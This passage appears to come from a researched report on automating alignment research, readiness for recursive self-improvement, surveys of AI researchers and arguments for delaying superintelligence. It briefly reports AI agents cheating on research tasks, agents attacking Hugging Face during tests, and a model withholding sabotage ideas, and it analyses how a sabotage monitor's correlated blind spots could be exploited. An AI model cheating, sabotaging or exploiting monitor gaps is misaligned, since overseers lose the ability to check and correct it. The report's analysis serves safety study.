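| Original case | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| Only 5 of the 100 proposals are sound | 4.75 | 9.5 | 67% |
| Unsound proposals are more persuasive, so 40% of them pass | 19 | 32 | 63% |
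| A second, independent review with the same error rates | 18 | 0.8 | 4% |
| A second review that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first | 19 | 8 | 30% |

In capabilities research, researchers would soon discover the unsound proposals that had passed, because the new model would do worse on its tests. But they might not discover that a safety method was unsound until the first critical try.

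Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could defeat the plan even if no AI is scheming. They worry most about tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The most important is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much it proves.

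People make mistakes about such things too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. But Bowkis and colleagues think an AI's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Some of its errors may also be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test could see the name. AI can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and it may eventually use arguments that they cannot follow.

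Copies of one model may also make the same errors because they have the same training, whereas human scientists have different teachers and blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing a real fault in a new model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that every study relies on the same false assumption and misses the fault because of it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 per cent, however many studies the copies run.

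The experiments by Chen and colleagues showed some signs of this. The agents used the same basic approach in 98 per cent of their attempts to cure flattery, following the most prominent earlier research. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final judge of whether they had cheated all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The 2.4 per cent figure therefore measures the cheating that copies of a model confirmed in other copies of the same model. Reviewers from a different model family would help, though they might have learned from much of the same text.

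Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI for research that people can't check directly, and consider neither ready. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope that its good work carries over, which requires some way to predict when it will. The other, scalable oversight, breaks a hard question into parts that people can judge, for example through a debate between two AIs. But some parts may still need expert judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on finished research projects that the AI has not seen, because the right answers are already known.

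They do not claim the plan is impossible, and their argument applies least to faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues accept much the same limit, since their agents have nothing to improve without a test. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may only appear during days of work. Trials would then take so long that safety might improve more slowly than capabilities.

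### Conitzer's objection

Conitzer, who cites Bowkis's paper, has a more basic objection. He thinks getting some help from AI is a good idea, but writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If people build a system to do all later alignment research, building it is their last piece of alignment work. Once they start it and stop taking part, the whole arrangement is either aligned with humanity or not, and nothing they learn afterwards can change that. They would therefore still have to solve the original problem themselves, using only what they knew when they started the system.

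Conitzer considers one possible exception. If the system could faithfully simulate human beings and consult them, people would in a sense still be taking part. But this is not feasible today and may never be. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of what people are like, and getting that kind of model right is already part of the alignment problem.

Defenders of the plan can reply that the first automated researcher only has to improve on the alignment work that people could do without it, while people continue to check its results. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that can do alignment research at the level of top experts from "hand-off", his term for the point when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Developers could reach the first stage long before the second and use the time to improve their methods. People would then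 do the last piece of human work later and with better tools.

The first system would also have an easier job than a superintelligence. It would need to report its results honestly and do competent work on questions that people can at least partly check, but nobody would have to trust it to run the world. Although it could look for knowledge it lacked, if it had the wrong aims, more research would make it more capable without giving it any reason to correct them. People would still have to get its aims roughly right, though they could be wrong about much else.

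This is a good answer to the literal version of the objection, and Conitzer seems to accept the modest use of AI that it defends. But it works only while people stay involved, and he doubts that they could. The process might be too fast or the judgements too complex for them. He mentions judges deciding on bail who see a computer's unexplained verdict that someone is "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI's verdict that an even more capable one can be trusted.

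Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce the human role. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. As people hand over each task, the delays caused by the remaining human tasks become more obvious. A company could therefore move from partial to full automation one step at a time, without deciding that its automated researcher was good enough to work alone.

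So far, there is little evidence that an AI can pass the test in the defenders' reply and improve on its developers' alignment work. Claude Sonnet 5 came within seven points of Anthropic's result for ten measurable faults in a model only slightly more capable than itself. Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. Conitzer has the impression that even people passionate about automated alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

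## What would count as enough understanding, and do researchers think it exists?

Someone who thinks people are not ready for recursive self-improvement should be able to describe what being ready would look like. The working group that Conitzer describes tried to do this in October 2026, at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for going ahead. One person could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

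The simplest conditions were to make the world more resilient, for example by fixing weaknesses in computer security. The most demanding was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another required some assurance that the AI would not use space probes to colonise most of the universe, and Conitzer does not think this was a joke. The members also had to work out what they would be permitting. If AI did all the work and people only approved each step, those people might approve steps they no longer understood because the AI argued they were safe.

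Conitzer suspects that the conditions varied so much because the members were picturing different futures. People would need to know something different for each of his three levels of outcome:

1. If AI became a much stronger version of today's systems but stayed mostly in the digital world, better security for computers and automated laboratories would prevent much of the harm.
2. If AI ran factories and robots but still reasoned in terms that people could understand, better security would not be enough. People would have to know what the AI was trying to do, and could at least hope to find out by following its reasoning.
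3. If AI thought in ways that people could not follow, nobody could check its reasoning, so its aims would have to be right already.

Some people doubt that AI could leave humans so far behind, because they believe humans can eventually understand anything, but Conitzer is less sure. He imagines an alien that can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but has too little intuition for the subject to ever think of the wheel. Similarly, people might be able to confirm each of an AI's predictions and still miss what the AI could do with them.

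Nobody can tell whether a list of conditions is complete without knowing which of these outcomes to prepare for. A cautious group could prepare for the most alien one, but it would need a way to tell that an AI's aims were right without being able to follow its reasoning, and nobody has such a method.

### Agreement among scientists

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a different kind of standard. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Gizmodo cites the statement as evidence that some experts who think superintelligence is imminent are not pleased about that prospect.

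An advantage of this standard is that nobody has to predict which outcome to prepare for. Scientists could demand different evidence as they learned more, and no company would be the judge of its own work. But scientists can agree and be wrong, as they were about the ether. They might also disagree even if the evidence were good. The statement also does not specify whose agreement counts.

The US public does not seem eager for AI development to go faster. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026. In the poll, 55 per cent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing, and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing. The question was about AI in general, so the result is only indirect evidence of views on superintelligence.

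### Safety cases and company thresholds

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before frontier training continues. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has the burden of proving that a platform is safe enough. Putting the same burden on AI developers is sensible, since the worst failures might be impossible to demonstrate beforehand.

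But a safety case can be flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that after thirty years of successful flying the aircraft must be safe anyway. An AI company that has released many models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

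Anthropic has had its own standard, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and Anthropic originally promised to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published plans for improving safety and on risk assessments.

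Under the old promise, Anthropic's decision to continue was supposed to depend on whether its safeguards were good enough. It now depends partly on how close its rivals are, which has nothing to do with how well anyone understands the model. Anthropic may be right that the world would be no safer if it stopped alone, but that is a reason to continue without enough understanding, not evidence that the understanding exists.

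Thresholds are also of little use if a company cannot tell when it has crossed them. In March 2026 Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quoted Anthropic's admission that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that it has crossed its threshold for AI research. Eight months later the company determined, based partly on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

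### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer wants to use its present model to build the next one. Its safety case might claim that if the model tries to sabotage its successor, people will find out in time to undo the damage. This is a modest claim, because nobody has to know what the model wants. Researchers call the approach AI control, and Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues developed it in 2023. The developer would need evidence that:

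1. a monitor sees all of the model's work that could affect its successor;
2. the monitor recognises sabotage when it sees it;
3. somebody acts on the monitor's alerts;
4. people can still reverse the damage by then.

Engineers can check what the monitor covers by listing every system the model can reach. This is ordinary security work, but OpenAI was not running its monitor on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

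Testers can check whether the monitor recognises sabotage by planting some in ordinary research work. If the monitor catches all *n* planted attempts, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than about 3/*n* of attempts like these, or about 1 per cent when *n* is 300. With a miss rate below 1 per cent, if the model had to get away with three separate acts and the monitor's mistakes were independent, the model's chance of success would be below one in a million.

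The 1 per cent applies only to the kinds of sabotage that the testers planted, and a more capable model might think of others. The testers could ask the model itself to play the saboteur, but it might withhold its best ideas. Planting ten times as many attempts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't cover other kinds. The monitor's mistakes may also not be independent. If it fails to recognise one method in a hundred, a model that happens to choose that method can use it three times without being caught. The chance of this is one in a hundred, not the one in a million it would be if the mistakes were independent.

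Companies can run drills to show that somebody will act on an alert, but staff may behave differently when a real alert would stop an expensive training run. In 2026, OpenAI's staff had several weeks of warning before the attack.

People can reverse the damage if the sabotaged successor is too weak to stop them from deleting or retraining it. They may be unable to if it is the first system that can defeat human correction, and researchers cannot be certain from tests on weaker systems which system that will be.

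The developer could argue instead that the model is not inclined to sabotage anything, but standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

This kind of evidence may be good enough for today's models, but in a fast transition the developer would have to repeat the work for each new model. If outsiders took as long as METR did to review Anthropic's July models, they might not finish judging the case for one model until its successor was already in use.

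### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They had invited 182. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. The rest worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

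Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 of the interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it, which is close to the view that understanding would fall short in a rapid transition. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement.

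But researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that such discussion was encouraged. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot". One professor said that academics treat a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A company researcher had watched one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be false.

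The two groups disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. An academic who expects obstacles may still doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, but not expect to face the problem soon. So the academics' scepticism about an explosion is not evidence that current understanding would be sufficient if they were wrong about the obstacles.

Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. Opinions were split. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk people are worried about. Conitzer's working group had the same difficulty. Inspectors could check whether companies had fixed known security flaws, but that would cover only the mildest outcome. A deep understanding of alignment would cover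 much more, but nobody knows how to check for it. Almost all the participants favoured measures to make companies more transparent, which would give people better evidence, though someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The sample was small and not random. The interviewers found ten of the participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author worked out the themes alone, and Claude helped sort the answers into categories. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. The interviews took place before the incidents and faster progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

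### What the surveys found

Larger surveys give a better idea of how common these views are. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported in November 2026 that over half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The result matches a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2 per cent wanted to slow down, 15.7 per cent a temporary halt, and 25.5 per cent to keep the current pace.

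Together, the first two groups make up 55 per cent. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the result is not firm evidence of a majority. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the response rate or the exact wording of the question, and researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

Almost two thirds of the respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Alliancy reports that 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough. When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people and 20.4 per cent chose misaligned AI. Some of those who want to slow down may therefore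 be more worried about criminals or governments than about AI that nobody can control.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run a much larger survey since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which covers people who had published at leading AI venues. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024, and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

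Scher said on TVW that this survey showed a median of about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". That slightly overstates the result, because the question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The results were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

A third survey, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, was larger still but had a lower response rate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they object to asking researchers for probabilities of disaster. Their survey included an open question about what worried people most. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3 per cent raised existential risk, though more mentioned control or alignment. Tech Brew (2025) gives the survey's size and its result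 on speed.

| Study | When people answered | Answers analysed | Response rate | A result on speed or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | About 40% against developing AI as quickly as possible, 29% for |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Median 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of power |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 | 14% | 20 of 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks |
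| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | Not given in press reports | 55% for slowing down or a temporary halt |

The 4 per cent figure comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends AI Impacts' survey as the better of the two. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that the way this survey asks about extinction promotes the idea of existential risk. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey.

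RAI UK's 3 per cent and AI Impacts' median of 10 per cent can both be correct because the questions were worded differently. A researcher may worry most about disinformation and still see a 10 per cent chance of something far worse.

### Why informed people disagree

Outsiders often have not seen the most important systems. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. To see what an ordinary user could learn, Conitzer asked an AI model to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, with some success. The resulting model was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. The exercise could not show what a company's best unreleased model can do with thousands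 of chips.

The surveys mostly measure the opinions of people without this access. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because they now publish less at the venues it draws on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of whom worked at such companies.

Inside access does not seem to make people more confident that they know enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no settled plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear path to one, according to @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade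 Research with 12 current and former laboratory employees. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade says the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and many of them worked on safety.

Sceptics answer that insiders have reasons to exaggerate. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed noted that companies benefit when investors believe their technology is about to become enormously powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But investors have a financial interest in playing down the danger. Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости* reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, dismissed the fears as nonsense. Conitzer also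 doubts that any company would advertise how much damage its product might do.

Incentives do not explain Hubinger's statement very well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and admitting that it has no settled plan was unlikely to help the sale. Dnes.bg suggests that recruitment may partly explain the statement, since Anthropic attracts researchers by telling them the technology is dangerous and needs their help. Its staff may therefore have been unusually worried before they saw any unreleased model, but that would not explain why they lack a plan.

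People also disagree about how quickly AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Two people could agree on what researchers know today and still disagree about whether it is enough, because one expects researchers to have nine years longer to learn the rest.

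Experience may explain some of these differences. Conitzer recalls that academics at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar disliked speculation about an intelligence explosion because earlier generations of researchers had damaged the field by promising too much. Researchers who joined companies during the following decade mostly saw AI do better than expected. Both groups learned from real events, but neither has seen an intelligence explosion.

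### What a survey can show about sufficiency

The Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus on safety a condition for developing superintelligence, and surveys of researchers are direct evidence of whether that consensus exists. In AI Impacts' survey, 51 per cent of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similar catastrophe. Even allowing for a low response rate, this result is hard to reconcile with a broad consensus that superintelligence will be safe.

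It is much harder to infer from a survey whether understanding is sufficient. A researcher who wants to slow down may be worried about jobs, and one who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may still want to go ahead for the benefits. Numerical answers also depend on how the question is framed. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The gap was larger in the previous round, at 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

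The previous round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did include a question about understanding. Only about 20 per cent of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This is discouraging, though people might be able to control a system without knowing the reason for every choice. Grace and colleagues also caution that AI researchers have no special skill in forecasting.

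Researchers are better placed to report what they can do now. Hubinger says nobody has a clear path to aligning superintelligence, and anyone who has one can refute him by describing it. Researchers could answer similar questions about claims in a safety case, such as whether anyone can show that a monitor would catch a model more capable than the models used to test it. They would have to explain their evidence, which others could check.

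## Should the transition be delayed, and for how long?

Researchers who think they know too little to make superintelligence safe can ask for more time to learn. Proposed delays range from a few months to two hundred years, and some people think a delay would do more harm than good. A long delay also needs somebody powerful enough to impose it on everyone, and that much power is itself dangerous.

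### A guardian for two hundred years

Goertzel (2011) proposed the longest delay with a stated length, up to 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* described an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would watch the whole world through surveillance systems, control a huge force of robots, and stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within the 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the delay to work out how to create that AI well. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considered a Nanny that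 would hold back superintelligence forever.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that increasingly small groups will be able to do increasing damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. His most important premise was that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good transition.

Muehlhauser and Salamon disputed that premise. According to the forum LessWrong, they replied that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. The Nanny would have to understand what people would oppose and accept correction when it was wrong. It would also be strong enough to defeat any attempt to correct it, so switching it on would be the first critical try.

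Goertzel answered that the Nanny would stay at roughly the same level of intelligence, so its designers would avoid what he considered the hardest problem, keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself. That would help, but the designers would still have to get the goals right at the start. Goertzel conceded that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to consider whether it was misinterpreting its goals. He also thought the problem might be more serious for an AGI whose designers understood its internal workings only weakly. He had in mind a close copy of the human brain, and expected AGI to have explicit goals instead, but his description fits today's language models well. Building a Nanny from them would require much of the knowledge that the delay was meant to provide.

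### A halt by treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI want governments to enforce the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. In their book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty imposing the ban would have no end date, although Bostrom thinks they want people to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the transition, which would take decades because those people would first have to grow up.

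A treaty requires states to agree and to detect cheating, but unlike the AI Nanny, it does not require anyone to align a powerful AI first. In 2011 Goertzel predicted that if the United States gave up AI on its own, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. A treaty binding all three would meet this objection only if each country could check what the others were doing. Bostrom warns that the necessary enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. A treaty with weaker enforcement might leave AI development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

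### Slowing down by a year or two

Amodei wants a much shorter delay, an extra year or two, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The Future of Life Institute quotes his warning that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

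Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they do not slow it down. The extra year or two would have to come from the steps that depend on other companies and governments. Anthropic made a similar request in June, calling for AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). It has not offered to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises a January essay in which Amodei said flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

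The 22 authors of the paper on intelligence explosions do not name a length of time. Chan and colleagues want governments to have the means to slow or stop an explosion if they need to:

1. Visibility: auditors inside the leading companies, and mandatory reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, where the research money goes and whether AI helps make high-stakes research decisions.
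2. Limits: safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and secure, isolated networks for AI research.
3. The means to stop: monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the option of shutting them down.
4. Agreements: international deals that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind, and tools for verifying such deals, developed in advance.

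A speed limit can amount to a substantial delay. If an explosion would compress three years of progress into one, holding AI to its earlier pace would add two years. Davidson and Houlden thought a software explosion would probably compress progress even more. But regulators could not enforce a limit without better measurements, which is a reason to start with visibility. By mid-2026, METR could no longer measure the best models on its own scale, and its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The high estimate would put a company in breach of almost any limit, while the low one would mean it had hardly sped up.

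### The November statement against Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute wants to act on recursive self-improvement without waiting for such agreements. In September its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement on AI by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. In November the institute turned its attention to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

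On 18 November it published its condemnation of Anthropic alongside a joint statement that many others had signed. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the joint statement, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that suits itself. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories.

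The signatories do not agree on timing. They include Soares and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. They could all sign the joint statement because it is an attack on Anthropic's conduct and contains no call for a delay. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, did call for one, saying that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

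Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that each new Claude model directly accelerates development of the next, and Mint reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. This is a reason not to rely on the company to slow down voluntarily. It does not show that a delay would be wise, since Anthropic may be right both about the danger and that its rivals will not stop.

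Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its closest reply came a week later, during a separate argument about whether AI should govern people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Amodei acknowledged "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but did not say where the limit should be. This answers only part of his critics' complaint, because they also object to what happens before full autonomy.

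### What a year's delay costs

The main argument for speed is that people are dying now. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the people alive. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end ordinary death and an unsuccessful one would kill everyone. Let *p* be the chance of failure if somebody launches it now, and *p*′ the chance after a year's delay. An average person's chance of surviving is 1 − *p* without the delay and 0.9925 × (1 − *p*′) with it. The delay therefore saves lives if

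*p* − *p*′ > 0.0075 × (1 − *p*′).

When the risk is small, the delay has to reduce it by about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10 per cent now, a year of work has to bring it below about 9.3 per cent. Safety researchers would have to remove about a fifteenth of the risk, which seems achievable if they are making any real progress.

The result depends on the assumptions. If superintelligence only halved the death rate, the required reduction would also halve, to just under 0.4 points. If failure killed half of humanity instead of everyone, it would double to about 1.5 points. The calculation treats every life equally and ignores futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, the outcome most of Christiano's estimates are about. It also assumes that delay doesn't change any other danger.

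More people would die during a longer delay. At the present death rate, 14 per cent of the people now alive would die during a 20-year halt, and the true figure would be higher because they would be getting older. Unlike a treaty, Goertzel's Nanny might prevent most of these deaths, since one of its jobs would be to help abolish disease and involuntary death.

Counting future generations changes the calculation a great deal, because human extinction would prevent them from living, while ordinary deaths would not. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance were an illustrative 0.1 per cent a year, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. This still does not mean waiting until the risk is zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed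 the risk from AI against other threats and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if such people make the decision.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. In 2014 he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, but in 2026 he compares it to a patient with severe heart disease, with the transition to superintelligence as the surgery. The patient may die during surgery, but will certainly die fairly soon without it. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

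His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If they survive its launch, he assumes they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40. On these assumptions, that is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

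Far fewer people would need to accept such a gamble if they could wait for the risk to fall. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This table applies the formula to several starting risks.

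| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

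The longest waits come when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate, or when the starting risk is extreme. Waiting is usually pointless if safety work hardly reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if it reduces the risk very quickly. Under the model, launching can be the recommended choice even when the danger is high, as in the second row, where the system has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

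That recommendation depends heavily on the death rate. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are decades from death. If the formula uses 0.75 per cent instead, and safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to 6 per cent. If it started at 20 per cent, they would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as these people aged, but far fewer people would die during a short delay than Bostrom's model implies.

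Bostrom also considers how other assumptions affect the length of the wait. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens it, since most of the extra centuries of life are far away. Expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. If a medical breakthrough greatly slowed ageing, people would lose much less by waiting, and he thinks it might then make sense to wait as long as 50 years.

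Bostrom's more detailed model distinguishes the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between that point and wide release. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress would then slow as they ran out of easier problems. Under the model, it is often best to pause for a few months or years once AGI can be built, and sometimes best to speed up beforehand to reach that point sooner. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in *Import AI 445* (2026) that, on the paper's analysis, slowing down might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

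This advice assumes that researchers can safely study the system before its launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, before any release. In an intelligence explosion, a company might also use an unreleased system to build the next one, so delaying its public release would not stop the dangerous process. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch but thinks his conclusions should also apply to a more gradual process.

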